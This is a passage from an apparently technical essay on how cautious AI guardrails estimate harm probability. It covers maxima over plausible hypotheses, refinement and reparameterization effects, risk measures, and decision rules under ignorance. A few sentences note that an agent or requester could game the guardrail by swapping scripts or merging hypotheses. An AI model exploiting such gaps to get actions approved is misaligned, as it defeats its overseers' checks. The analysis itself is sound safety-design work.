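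Another response is to accept that the guardrail will reject anything unfamiliar. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) studies an agent that must learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. The agent considers every model whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the best, and chooses the plan whose worst-case value across these models is highest. The paper's guarantee requires the margin to grow with the logarithm of the number of models. Going from a thousand models to a million only doubles that logarithm, so the number of models itself has a fairly mild effect on the margin.

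Contrived models are a bigger problem for this agent. Uehara and Sun prove that, given enough data, the agent will do nearly as well as any plan that the records cover. They measure coverage by comparing each model's error in the situations the plan would lead to with its error in the recorded situations. If some model matches the truth in every recorded situation but not in those the plan would lead to, the measure is infinite and their result guarantees nothing. The agent may then reject an excellent plan because a model predicts a disaster that the records don't rule out.

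Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the amount of caution depend on how many similar cases the training data contain. They report that their method avoids catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning at little cost to average performance. Suppose the only outcomes are harm and no harm, and none of n similar cases led to harm. A harm probability of p then has a relative likelihood of (1 − p)ⁿ, so a cutoff of α includes every p up to

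1 − α^(1/n).

With α at 0.05, the highest plausible harm probability is 0.95 after one safe case, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. With no similar cases, it is 1 for any cutoff. Copies of a hypothesis don't change these numbers, but the definition of "similar" does. In this method, similarity depends on the features a neural network has learned, so a different network could give a different estimate from the same records.

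Likelihood methods for neural networks also avoid many contrived hypotheses in practice, because they never search for them. The 2025 method of Löhr and colleagues trains a limited number of networks, starting them from confident and conflicting predictions and stopping each at a chosen relative likelihood. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses a single trained network and shifts its scores for each possible answer as far as the cutoff allows. The paper describes the likelihood measure as prior-free, but the restricted search excludes some hypotheses much as a very small prior would. Each shift applies to every input at once, so it can't produce a hypothesis that leaves all the recorded predictions unchanged and predicts disaster for one new script.

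## What happens to the maximum when the pieces differ or the hypotheses form a continuum?

Splitting a hypothesis into versions with different probabilities of harm can change the maximum, even if every version passes the threshold. Suppose a hypothesis gives a script a 5% chance of destroying records, but the risk depends on which of two disk controllers the server has, and nobody knows which. An engineer replaces the hypothesis with two equally weighted versions, one for each controller, with harm probabilities of 0.1% and 9.9%. The past evidence is equally likely under both, so the average is still 5%. But the maximum rises to 9.9%, so a guardrail that blocks scripts when the maximum exceeds 8% now blocks this one.

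An average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so without a threshold, refinement never lowers the maximum and merging never raises it. If the engineer merges everything into one hypothesis, the maximum equals the average. If the engineer keeps adding details until the script is certain to destroy records under some versions and certain not to under the rest, the maximum is 1.

If only hypotheses with posteriors above a threshold count, splitting may leave some versions below it. Splitting each of the two versions into one in which harm is certain and one in which it is certain not to happen gives four versions. The two that predict no harm have posteriors of 0.4995 and 0.4505, and the two that predict harm have posteriors of 0.0495 and 0.0005.

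| List | Posterior average | Maximum over all versions | α rule, α = 0.1 | α rule, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two versions | 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Four versions, all certain | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product rule also gives 1 for the last list, because every version that predicts no harm scores zero.

The α rule's guarantee can hold for each list, but the quantity it bounds differs between them. The true harm probability is 5% with one hypothesis and either 0 or 1 with four, so with four a valid bound has to be 1 if the script would destroy the records. If the posteriors in the example are also the priors, limiting the guarantee's chance of failure to 5% requires an α below about 0.0025 when the more probable of the two harmful versions is true. An α of 0.1 gives no guarantee in that case, and with it the rule estimates a harm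 probability of zero in this example.

The same choice arises with the universal prior, a theoretical ideal for prediction that covers every computable hypothesis. One definition is the probability that a deterministic computer produces each output when given random coin flips as input. Another is a weighted average over a list of probabilistic hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors. They also note that the weighted average is itself one of the hypotheses on the list. The same predictions can therefore come from many deterministic programs, many probabilistic hypotheses or a single hypothesis. The average harm probability is the same in all three cases, but the maximum could be anything from that average up to 1.

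### Chance inside a hypothesis and uncertainty between hypotheses

Statisticians call randomness inside a hypothesis "aleatoric" and lack of knowledge about which hypothesis is true "epistemic". Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two by dividing the variance of a prediction. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with posterior average p̄, their formula becomes

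p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first term on the right is the variance due to chance, and the second is the variance due to disagreement between hypotheses. In the example, the total is always 0.0475. With one hypothesis, all of it is due to chance. With two versions, 0.0451 is due to chance and 0.0024 to disagreement, and with four, all of it is due to disagreement. Refinement moves variance from the first term to the second, which changes the maximum but not the average.

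According to Haußmann and colleagues, the division usually depends on the set of models. A die roll, for example, is random only for a model that leaves out the microscopic details. They add that standard quantum mechanics treats events such as radioactive decay as random by physical law, so no richer set of hypotheses would make them predictable. Most server failures are probably more like the die roll, in that a more detailed model could predict them better.

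Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. *Position* (2025) describes two schools. If a straight line is fitted to curved data, one school would call the leftover error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while the other would not, because a curve could.

*Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), an expert panel's review of guidelines for estimating earthquake hazard, compares two models for a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region. The other assumes an uncertain number of faults, with uncertain locations, orientations and stresses. Since little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard. But they give very different fractiles. A fractile is the level that the hazard stays below with a stated probability, such as 84%, given the uncertainty about the models.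 The panel concludes that any decision based on fractiles depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of how much uncertainty to put into the model. A maximum over plausible hypotheses works like a very high fractile, so the same objection applies to it.

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested this on a model of cracking welds in nuclear reactors. They kept the inputs' probability distributions the same and changed only which inputs counted as chance and which as lack of knowledge, running nine million simulations for each classification. When they pooled the simulations, the classification made almost no difference, with a crack starting within 60 years in 96.17% to 96.26% of them. They then considered a cautious engineer who averages the failure pressure over chance and designs for a pressure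 that this average exceeds with 95% probability. That design pressure varied by more than 30 megapascals between classifications.

Fractiles are still used. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* compares thirty studies of individual sites partly by the ratio of the 84th to the 16th fractile. If the panel is right, some differences between sites may reflect how detailed the models were.

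The panel accepts some caution. If the average hazard is likely to change during a building's lifetime, the designer should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building costs much more than a later reduction in the estimate would save. Similarly, if an engineer can look up the disk controller in a minute, the estimate will soon be either 0.001 or 0.099, so it makes sense to wait. Listing the two versions separately shows both possible values, which a single hypothesis hides. But the case for waiting depends on the check being available, and someone who uses averages can take that into account too.

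The distinction matters more when an action is repeated. If every run of a script has a separate 5% chance of destroying records, twenty runs have a 64% chance of at least one loss. If there is instead a 5% probability that the script always destroys records on this server and a 95% probability that it never does, the chance of a loss over twenty runs is still 5%. Replacing the first hypothesis with "always" and "never" therefore changes the predictions for a series of runs, though the average for a single run stays the same.

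Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, define chance through exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that beliefs about an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes correspond to exactly one distribution of weight over fixed rates. A designer could therefore stop refining the hypotheses once each one specifies a fixed rate. This seems reasonable for a script that runs thousands of times. For an action that nobody has tried, the designer first has to decide which other actions belong to the same sequence.

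Liou and Abrahamson (2023) argue in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* that the classification is unambiguous once someone has chosen a model with a certain level of simplification. That may be enough to keep the classification consistent, but the maximum still depends on the level chosen.

### A threshold on density

When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible rate of harm, each single rate has a probability of zero, so none passes a fixed cutoff on posterior probability. The obvious substitute is a cutoff on density, the probability per unit of the variable, but the result then depends on the choice of variable.

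Suppose that harm occurs at an unknown constant rate r, and that a system has run for 100 units of exposure (days, for example) without any. The probability of this record is exp(−100r). With a flat prior on the rate, the posterior density is

100 exp(−100r),

and its mean is 0.01. The peak is at zero. The density is at least a tenth of the peak as long as exp(−100r) ≥ 0.1, which means up to r = ln(10)/100 ≈ 0.023.

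If we describe the same posterior by u = ln r, a small step in u corresponds to a step r times as large in the rate, so the density over u is 100r exp(−100r). This density peaks at r = 0.01 and then stays above a tenth of its peak until r reaches about 0.049. A third designer might use units of exposure per harm, 1/r, which multiplies the density over the rate by r².

| Variable | Rates kept | Their posterior probability | Maximum | Posterior mean of r |
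|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 to 0.023 | 90% | 0.023 | 0.01 |
| ln r | 0.0004 to 0.049 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| 1/r | 0.0027 to 0.067 | 77% | 0.067 | 0.01 |

All three rows describe the same beliefs, unlike the flat priors in different variables. Yet with a limit of 0.03, a guardrail would permit another unit of exposure under the first description and block it under the other two.

Other variables can move the maximum much further. If the variable is 1/r⁹, the peak itself is at a rate of 0.1. If it is r², the density is infinite at zero, so no positive rate has a density within a tenth of the peak, and the estimate is zero.

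The continuous version of the coverage rule takes the maximum over the densest region containing 90% of the posterior. This gives 0.023 when the variable is the rate and 0.039 when it is the rate's logarithm. As with separate hypotheses, the result cannot fall below a fixed value, which here is the 90th percentile of the rate, 0.023 whichever variable is used.

Druilhet and Marin (2007) give an even simpler example in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*. Take a flat prior on a probability and a single trial in which the event occurs. The posterior density then peaks at a probability of 1. If the variable is the log-odds, the peak corresponds to a probability of 2/3, and if it is the odds, to 1/3. So one harmful trial could put the "most probable" probability of harm anywhere from 1/3 to 1, depending on the scale.

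Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) replaces each weight in a simple model with its reciprocal. The model can still represent the same functions with the same probabilities, but the weights with the highest density now give a less smooth prediction. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that current approximate methods for Bayesian neural networks can assign different densities to two parameter settings that produce the same function. A guardrail that selected networks by density could therefore include one of these settings and exclude the other.

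### Regions that don't depend on the variable

Statisticians have several ways to select the same rates whichever variable the designer uses. One is to keep the rates whose likelihood is at or above a cutoff. Likelihood isn't a density over hypotheses, so it doesn't change with the variable. In the example, the likelihood is at least a tenth of its highest value up to r = 0.023, whether the designer uses r, ln r or 1/r. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* calls such intervals strictly invariant. But a likelihood cutoff also keeps contrived hypotheses that fit the data, as it did with separate hypotheses. And if the likelihood depends on other unknown quantities, such as how often the log misses a loss, the designer has to either set them to their best-fitting values or use a prior to average over them.

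Druilhet and Marin keep the posterior but divide its density by a reference density, that of the Jeffreys measure. The Jeffreys density is the square root of the Fisher information, which describes how sharply the planned experiment would distinguish a value from its neighbours. A change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

This method has to assume an experimental plan. If the engineers planned to run the system for exactly 100 units and count the harms, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/r. The ratio is then proportional to √r exp(−100r), and the cutoff of a tenth gives a maximum of 0.038. If they instead planned to stop at the first harm or at 100 units, whichever came first, the Fisher information is proportional to (1 − exp(−100r))/r², a formula that Druilhet and Marin use for equipment lifetimes, and the maximum is 0.045.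 Either plan could produce the same record of 100 units without harm. O'Reilly's *The likelihood principle and reference priors* raises this objection to Jeffreys's rule for choosing priors. The rule conflicts with the likelihood principle, under which experimenters' unrealized intentions shouldn't affect the conclusions drawn from the data.

The Fisher information also has to exist and be positive. Druilhet and Marin acknowledge that the Jeffreys measure doesn't exist in many important problems. For a guardrail, one such problem arises when an unknown share of losses goes unrecorded. The number of recorded losses then depends only on the true rate multiplied by the share recorded. Many combinations give the same product, so no amount of logging can distinguish them. The determinant of the Fisher information is therefore zero everywhere, and the method would have to divide by zero.

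Designers can choose another reference measure. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that density peaks become invariant when the density is relative to a stated metric (a rule for measuring distances between parameter values) and the metric changes along with the variable. Jermyn's *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* (2005) also uses a metric to make estimates invariant. But someone has to decide whether rates of 0.001 and 0.002 are as far apart as 0.101 and 0.102, which differ by the same amount, or as 0.1 and 0.2, which have the same ratio. *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences* (2007) notes that each reference measure gives a plausible region and that it isn't clear how to choose among them.

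A third approach, "relative belief", divides the posterior density by the prior density. Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, treat a ratio above 1 as evidence for a value and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it. The ratio equals the value's likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the prior, so a cutoff relative to the highest ratio selects the same values as a likelihood cutoff, 0.023 in the example.

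An absolute cutoff depends on the prior, which has to be proper, meaning that its total weight is 1. A flat prior over all positive rates isn't proper, so the designer has to choose an upper limit for the range. The ratio is above 1 for rates up to r = 0.023 if the range ends at 0.1, and up to r = 0.046 if it ends at 1. The additional high rates fit the record badly, which lowers the average likelihood and raises the ratio for every other rate.

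A ratio above 1 is also a demanding threshold for a guardrail, which needs to keep hypotheses that the data merely fail to rule out. *Support sets* allow lower thresholds. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) illustrates them with the effect of the drug dexamethasone on deaths among hospitalized patients, measured as a log hazard ratio, where negative values mean fewer deaths. Values from −0.27 to −0.1 have at least ten times as much support as the alternative hypothesis. Values from −0.37 to 0 (no effect) have at least one-tenth as much support as the alternative, so the data don't strongly contradict them. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes the choice of threshold as arbitrary and warns that the set can be empty if the threshold is too high.

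The own-prior rule uses the same ratio, and its guarantee extends to a continuum if densities replace probabilities, even though the true rate then has a prior probability of zero. With δ = 0.05 and a flat prior on rates up to 0.1, the maximum is 0.053. With a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the rate, for rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, the maximum is 0.033. Both sets have the guarantee if the designer fixes the prior in advance, and rewriting that prior in another variable changes neither set.

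None of these methods makes the maximum independent of refinement. According to *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024), the relative belief ratio of a merged hypothesis is the average of its versions' ratios, weighted by their priors. In the variant of the server example where the restore test favoured mild corruption over severe, the ratios are 0.5 for "the backups are corrupt", 0.83 for the mild version and 0.17 for the severe one. With a cutoff of 0.2, the merged hypothesis stays in the set, and its updated harm probability is 0.30. After the split, only the mild version stays, and its updated harm probability is 0.20.

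### What a grid does to the prior of the truth

Bengio and colleagues restrict their results to countable sets of hypotheses. Their convergence result for independent data comes from a theorem about a truth drawn at random from the prior. In a countable set, the theorem covers every hypothesis with a positive prior, because an exception would have a positive probability of being drawn. In a continuum, each rate has a probability of zero, so a particular truth could be an exception without contradicting the theorem. The α rule requires α to be smaller than δπ, which is zero in a continuum, so no positive α satisfies it.

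A designer could replace the continuum with a grid. Suppose the grid divides the rates from 0 to 0.1 into equal intervals with equal priors, and the system has again run for 100 units without harm. With 100 intervals, each has a prior of 0.01, so δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.0005. A finer grid lowers the prior of the interval that contains the truth.

| Interval width | Prior of each interval | Maximum with α fixed at 0.0005 | Maximum with α lowered to 0.05 × prior |
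|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0018 | 0.053 |

With a fixed α, the estimate falls towards zero as the grid gets finer, because each interval's posterior shrinks while the running total doesn't. On the finest grid, the maximum is below the posterior mean of 0.01. If the designer lowers α in proportion to the prior, the interval width cancels out and the maximum matches the own-prior rule's 0.053.

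Evans and Jang recommend setting the width by "the difference that matters", the largest difference that has no practical importance in the application. They argue that such a width always exists because measurements have finite accuracy. For harm rates, though, the designer must still choose a scale for measuring differences. A difference of 0.001 may not matter between 0.050 and 0.051, but it matters a great deal between 0.0001 and 0.0011.

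Intervals of equal length on the logarithmic scale handle this better, but the prior on the interval containing the true rate then depends on that rate. With a flat prior on the rate and 100 such intervals from 0.000001 to 0.1, an interval near 0.05 has a prior of about 0.058, while one near 0.00001 has a prior of about 0.00001. An α of 0.0005 then meets the condition for a 5% chance of failure only for true rates above about 0.009. This may be acceptable for a guardrail, since underestimating a high rate is the more dangerous mistake.

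Even with a suitable α, the guarantee for an interval is weaker than the one for a true hypothesis on the list. An interval treated as a single hypothesis predicts the average of what its rates predict, and the theorem limits the chance of dropping it when the data follow that average. If the true rate is drawn at random from the interval, the chance of failure is therefore at most δ on average, but it can be higher for some rates. If the grid consists of single points and the truth lies between two of them, no hypothesis on the list is true and the theorem doesn't apply.

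## Can any cautious estimate be independent of how the hypotheses are described?

A designer can stop the maximum from depending on the choice of variable, but the maximum still changes when someone splits a hypothesis into versions that give different probabilities of harm. Under two mild conditions, the posterior average is the only estimate that never changes when a hypothesis is split, so replacing the maximum with a different cautious estimate doesn't solve this problem.

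### Why only the average survives refinement

Suppose an estimate depends only on how the posterior weight is spread over harm probabilities. Two lists of hypotheses that both put 90% of the weight on a harm probability of 0.01 and 10% on 0.5 then get the same estimate, however many hypotheses each list has. Suppose also that the estimate is m whenever every hypothesis gives harm probability m. Finally, suppose that refining a hypothesis into several versions leaves the estimate unchanged if the past evidence was equally likely under all of them.

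Suppose the posterior weight is spread in any way over hypotheses whose weighted average probability of harm is m. A designer could have reached this spread by refining a single hypothesis that gives harm a probability of m, because a hypothesis's harm probability is the weighted average of its versions' harm probabilities. The estimate for the single hypothesis is m and refinement doesn't change it, so the estimate for the spread is also m, which is the posterior average.

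For the committee with nine members at 1% and one at 90%, any estimate above the average of 9.9% breaks one of the conditions. A good prior doesn't prevent this, because the argument applies to any posterior weights.

If a designer drops the requirement that the estimate equal m when all the hypotheses agree on m, the same reasoning shows that the estimate is some function of the average, such as twice the average. But blocking an action when twice the average exceeds 0.20 is the same as blocking it when the average exceeds 0.10, so the designer has only lowered the limit. This is a legitimate way to be cautious, and refinement doesn't affect it. However, it treats the divided committee exactly like a committee whose ten members all say 9.9%, and the maximum was meant to treat them differently.

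A designer could instead let the estimate depend on more than the spread of weight. The α rule does this by testing entries one at a time, so even splitting an entry into identical pieces can change its estimate. An estimate could avoid this by using information about which entries belong together, but someone would have to supply the grouping.

Researchers in finance and insurance have proved similar results about measures of risk. They call a measure "law-invariant" if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich, 2026) studies such measures when they never fall as a loss becomes more spread out around the same average. Suppose there is even one gamble with an average of zero that can be added to any certain loss, at any scale, without raising the measured risk. Given a continuity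 condition, the measure then depends only on the average loss, so an insurer who used it would charge no margin for risk. The theorem lets the gamble grow without limit, so it applies more directly to losses of money than to probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) has a related uniqueness theorem. It applies when someone calculates a statistic of their losses under each model and then combines the results across models. Expected loss is the only statistic for which a single merged model can always give the same answer, and that model must be the ordinary weighted average of the originals.

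### Percentiles, tail means and exponential averages

The remaining option is to accept an estimate that changes when hypotheses are refined. Three well-known measures have this property but avoid some of the faults of a maximum with a threshold.

The 90th percentile is the lowest harm probability that has at least 90% of the posterior weight at or below it. The tail mean is the average harm probability over the worst part of the weight, for example the worst 10%. (In finance it is called "expected shortfall".) The exponential average is

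(1/γ) ln Σ q e^(γp),

where q is a hypothesis's posterior and p its harm probability. It is close to the ordinary average when γ is small and close to the maximum when γ is very large. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) lists the percentile, the exponential average and the maximum as law-invariant measures, and the tail mean is law-invariant too.

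Dividing a hypothesis into identical pieces therefore can't affect any of them. In the earlier list, B, D and E have posteriors of 0.896, 0.100 and 0.004 and harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9. The 90th percentile is 0.5, the mean of the worst 10% is 0.52, and the exponential average with γ = 10 is 0.39. Splitting D into ten pieces changes the α rule's estimate but none of these three.

Changing the variable also has no effect if the designer converts the prior correctly. In the example with 100 units of exposure and no harm, the mean of the worst 10% is 0.033 whichever variable the designer uses, just as the 90th percentile was always 0.023.

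A high percentile can have a guarantee like the coverage rule's. As long as the combined posterior of the true hypothesis's pieces stays above the floor of δπ, less than 1 − δπ of the weight can be on harm probabilities lower than the true one, so the percentile at level 1 − δπ is at least the true harm probability. If D is true and δ is 0.05, the designer needs the 99th percentile, which is 0.5 no matter how many pieces D is split into.

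Full-weight copies still distort all three measures because they change the spread. Listing B ten times lowers the 90th percentile from 0.5 to 0.001, the tail mean from 0.52 to 0.06, and the exponential average from 0.39 to 0.18.

Refinement changes them too, as the three lists from the disk-controller example show.

| List | Posterior average | 90th percentile | Mean of worst 10% | Exponential average, γ = 10 |
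|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two versions | 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.062 |
| Four versions, all certain | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The percentile rises, then drops to zero once 95% of the weight is on versions that predict no harm. The tail mean and the exponential average only rise. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, call a measure "dilatation monotone" if merging possibilities into their average never raises it. They prove that a law-invariant measure has this property if it meets a continuity condition and is quasiconvex, meaning a blend of two risks is never rated riskier than the worse of the two. The tail mean and the exponential average meet these conditions, but percentiles aren't generally quasiconvex.

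For a measure with these properties, Rahsepar and Xanthos also show that the value for a full distribution is the upper limit of the values obtained by merging it into finitely many groups. A designer who groups hypotheses can therefore underestimate the tail mean but never overestimate it, and fine enough groups bring the result as close as needed. This makes the tail mean easier to protect from manipulation than a percentile or the α rule, because someone who wants an action approved can gain only by merging hypotheses, and a reviewer knows to look for harmful possibilities hidden inside broad ones.

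### Choosing without any weights

Copies of a hypothesis distort the estimate by changing the weights, so one might try to use no weights. Decision theorists have studied this approach since the early 1950s under the name "decisions under ignorance". They list the options as rows of a table and the possible states of the world as columns, and look for a rule that picks a row without using probabilities.

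In *Games Against Nature* (1951), John Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, column duplication, requires the recommended choice to stay the same if someone adds a column that duplicates an existing one (TU Delft, *Lecture Slides Chapter 10*, 2010). Without weights, an added copy can't be distinguished from half of a divided hypothesis, so the axiom covers both cases. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers it the property that best captures complete ignorance.

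In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz look for a criterion that doesn't presuppose a fixed list of states. They combine column duplication with three other requirements: choices must come from a consistent ranking, the labels of the states must not matter, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high. As Maskin states the theorem, a rule meets all four requirements only if it compares options solely by their best and worst outcomes.

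*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof that also works for harm probabilities. Let L be a low harm probability and H a high one. Suppose that under three hypotheses one script has harm probabilities of (L, L, H) and another has (H, H, L). Each script has the same harm probability under the first two hypotheses, so we can merge them, which leaves (L, H) and (H, L). These differ only in their labels, so the scripts rank equally. Relabelling (H, H, L) as (L, H, H) shows that (L, L, H) and (L, H, H) also rank equally. A script with (L, x, H), where x is between L and H, is no better than (L, L, H) and no worse than (L, H, H), so it ranks equally with both, whatever the value of x.

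The same argument works for any number of hypotheses. With a thousand, a script that is dangerous under one of them ranks equally with a script that is dangerous under 999. This is a serious drawback of ignoring duplicates, but it follows from the premises, because someone who knows nothing about the weights can't rule out that the 999 are pieces of one improbable hypothesis.

Hurwicz's own rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. Milnor gets from this rule to maximin, which considers only the worst outcome, by adding convexity, the requirement that a state-by-state blend of two equally good options is no worse than either. For example, (H, H, L) and (H, L, H) are equally good, so a half-and-half blend is no worse. The blend's worst outcome is still H, but its best is now halfway between L and H. Repeating the step brings the best outcome as close to H as we like without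 making the option worse, so only the worst outcome can matter. For harm probabilities, maximin means choosing the action with the lowest maximum probability of harm, so these axioms support using the maximum when there are no weights.

Equal weights also have an axiomatic defence. According to Maskin, Milnor derived them by replacing the column duplication axiom with the requirement that adding the same amount to every entry in a column never changes the choice. Maximin violates this requirement. Suppose script X has harm probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30 under two hypotheses, and script Y has 0.20 and 0.25. Maximin favours Y because its maximum is lower. If the engineers then learn that both scripts are 0.20 more dangerous under the first hypothesis, X has 0.30 and 0.30 while Y has 0.40 and 0.25, so maximin switches to X. Equal weights favour X both before and after the change, because it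 raises both scripts' averages by the same amount.

### Gustafsson's impossibility proof

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that sensitivity to how people divide up the states is no reason to prefer other rules to equal weights, because every plausible rule has it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, begins with an example in which equal weights look bad. One option is worth 8 in one state and 2 in another, and a second option is worth 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option wins by 5 to 4. If someone splits the second state into two duplicates, the values become 8, 2, 2 and 1, 7, 7, and the second option wins by 5 to 4. (If the duplicates shared the original state's weight of 1/2, the first option would still win.)

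He then lists five conditions. The ranking must be transitive. Adding another option must not change how two existing options compare. If two options differ only by a swap of two states, neither more probable than the other, they must rank equally. Splitting a state into duplicates must not change the ranking. The last condition, which he calls the strong principle of statewise dominance, is that an option must rank higher than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

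No rule can satisfy all five, and the proof needs only three options.

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before state 2 is split into 2a and 2b, option o1 is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while o2 is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Swapping the values in the two states turns o1 into o2, so they rank equally, and splitting state 2 must not change this. After the split, swapping the values in states 1 and 2b turns o2 into o3, so these rank equally too. By transitivity, o1 and o3 rank equally. But o3 is as good as o1 in states 1 and 2b and better in state 2a, so it should rank higher.

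Maximin satisfies the other four conditions but violates strong dominance. The worst outcome of both o1 and o3 is 1, so maximin ranks them equally. Hurwicz's rule has the same fault, and minimax regret violates both strong dominance and the condition about adding options. The leximin rule breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks o3 above o1, but it is sensitive to splitting because o1 and o2 tie before the split and o2 ranks higher afterwards. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes giving a weight to every rank from worst to best. If the middle rank has any weight, o2 again ranks higher after the split.

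A guardrail may be able to tolerate ties, since it approves or blocks one action at a time and doesn't have to choose between o1 and o3. But because of the tie, an agent could replace a script that fails under one hypothesis with a script that fails under two without changing the guardrail's estimate.

The proof doesn't apply once there is a prior. If state 1 has weight 1/2 and states 2a and 2b have weight 1/4 each, state 1 is more probable than state 2b, so the condition about swaps no longer requires o2 and o3 to be ranked equally. The weighted averages are 1.5 for o1 and o2 and 1.75 for o3, and the average satisfies all five conditions. Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem doesn't apply either, because labels matter when states have different weights. A prior helps a maximum with a threshold much less. If all three states pass the threshold, the maximum still ranks o1 and o3 equally, although o3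 is better in a state with a quarter of the weight.

Gustafsson doesn't claim to have solved the problem of how to divide up the states. He considers counting two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but expects this to produce a vast number of states. For example, "the backups are corrupt and the coin in another city lands heads" and "the backups are corrupt and the coin in another city lands tails" would count as different states, since someone could bet on the coin.

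### Sinn's defence of equal weights

In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (1980), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn defends equal weights without appealing to column-by-column axioms. He assumes only that people can rank their options consistently and that they accept the independence axiom, under which replacing a lottery prize with an equally good one makes the lottery neither better nor worse.

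His argument extends a trick by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn contains black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and a player wins $100 by guessing the colour of the ball drawn. People usually pay less to play this game than to play with an urn they know is half black and half white. Raiffa suggests choosing the colour by flipping a fair coin, which makes the chance of winning 50% whatever the ratio. If 30% of the balls are black, for example, the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Players with no preference between the colours typically say they would pay no more to use the coin than to choose the colour themselves. Their answers are inconsistent, because the coin version has the same known 50% chance of winning as the half-and-half urn, for which they would pay more.

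Sinn applies this to any number of states. Suppose an option yields one of n prizes, depending on which of n states is true. Repeatedly moving every prize along by one state gives n different options. Someone who preferred one of these options to another would be treating some states as more plausible than others, so a person with no such opinion must find them equally good. By the independence axiom, a random draw among them is as good as the original option. In this draw, each prize has a probability of 1/n whichever state is true. The person should therefore value the original option as if each state had a known probability of 1/n.

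The maximum violates independence, which can make a guardrail behave strangely. Suppose exactly one of two disks is faulty. One script destroys records if the first disk is faulty, and another does so if the second is. Each script has a maximum harm probability of 1. If the agent tosses a coin to choose a script, the harm probability is 1/2 under both hypotheses. A guardrail with a limit of 0.6 would approve the coin toss and then block the chosen script. If the hypotheses have equal weights, the average harm probability is 1/2 for the toss and for each script.

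Sinn recognizes that his argument doesn't settle which states to list. He discusses the eighteenth-century mathematician D'Alembert, who considered the chance of getting a particular side of a coin at least once in two throws. D'Alembert reasoned that the second throw is unnecessary if that side comes up first, so he counted three cases and concluded that the chance was 2/3. For a fair coin, it is 3/4. Sinn replies that if D'Alembert saw no reason to think any of the three cases more plausible than the others, he was right to give each 1/3. But there was a reason, and he would have seen it if he had drawn a tree diagram with one fork for each throw.

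The statistician Leonard Savage raised a harder case. Someone draws two balls from an urn that contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. As with the two coins on display, the probability of one of each is 1/3 if we count three cases and 1/2 if we count the two orders separately. Sinn suggests that people who can't choose between the two lists should give each a weight of 1/2, which makes the probability 5/12.

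This still depends on how the hypotheses are described, because someone has to choose which divisions to include. Someone could add another division, "one of each colour" and "both the same colour", which gives 1/2. With a weight of 1/3 on each of the three divisions, the answer becomes 4/9. Sinn's theorem covers how to treat alternatives that someone already regards as equally plausible. It doesn't apply if a prior already assigns them different probabilities.

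### Inference that doesn't depend on vocabulary

Halpern and Koller ask whether any method of drawing conclusions about probabilities could be independent of the vocabulary used to describe the hypotheses. They consider methods without a prior that start from a set of statements, such as "at least 90% of restore tests succeed".

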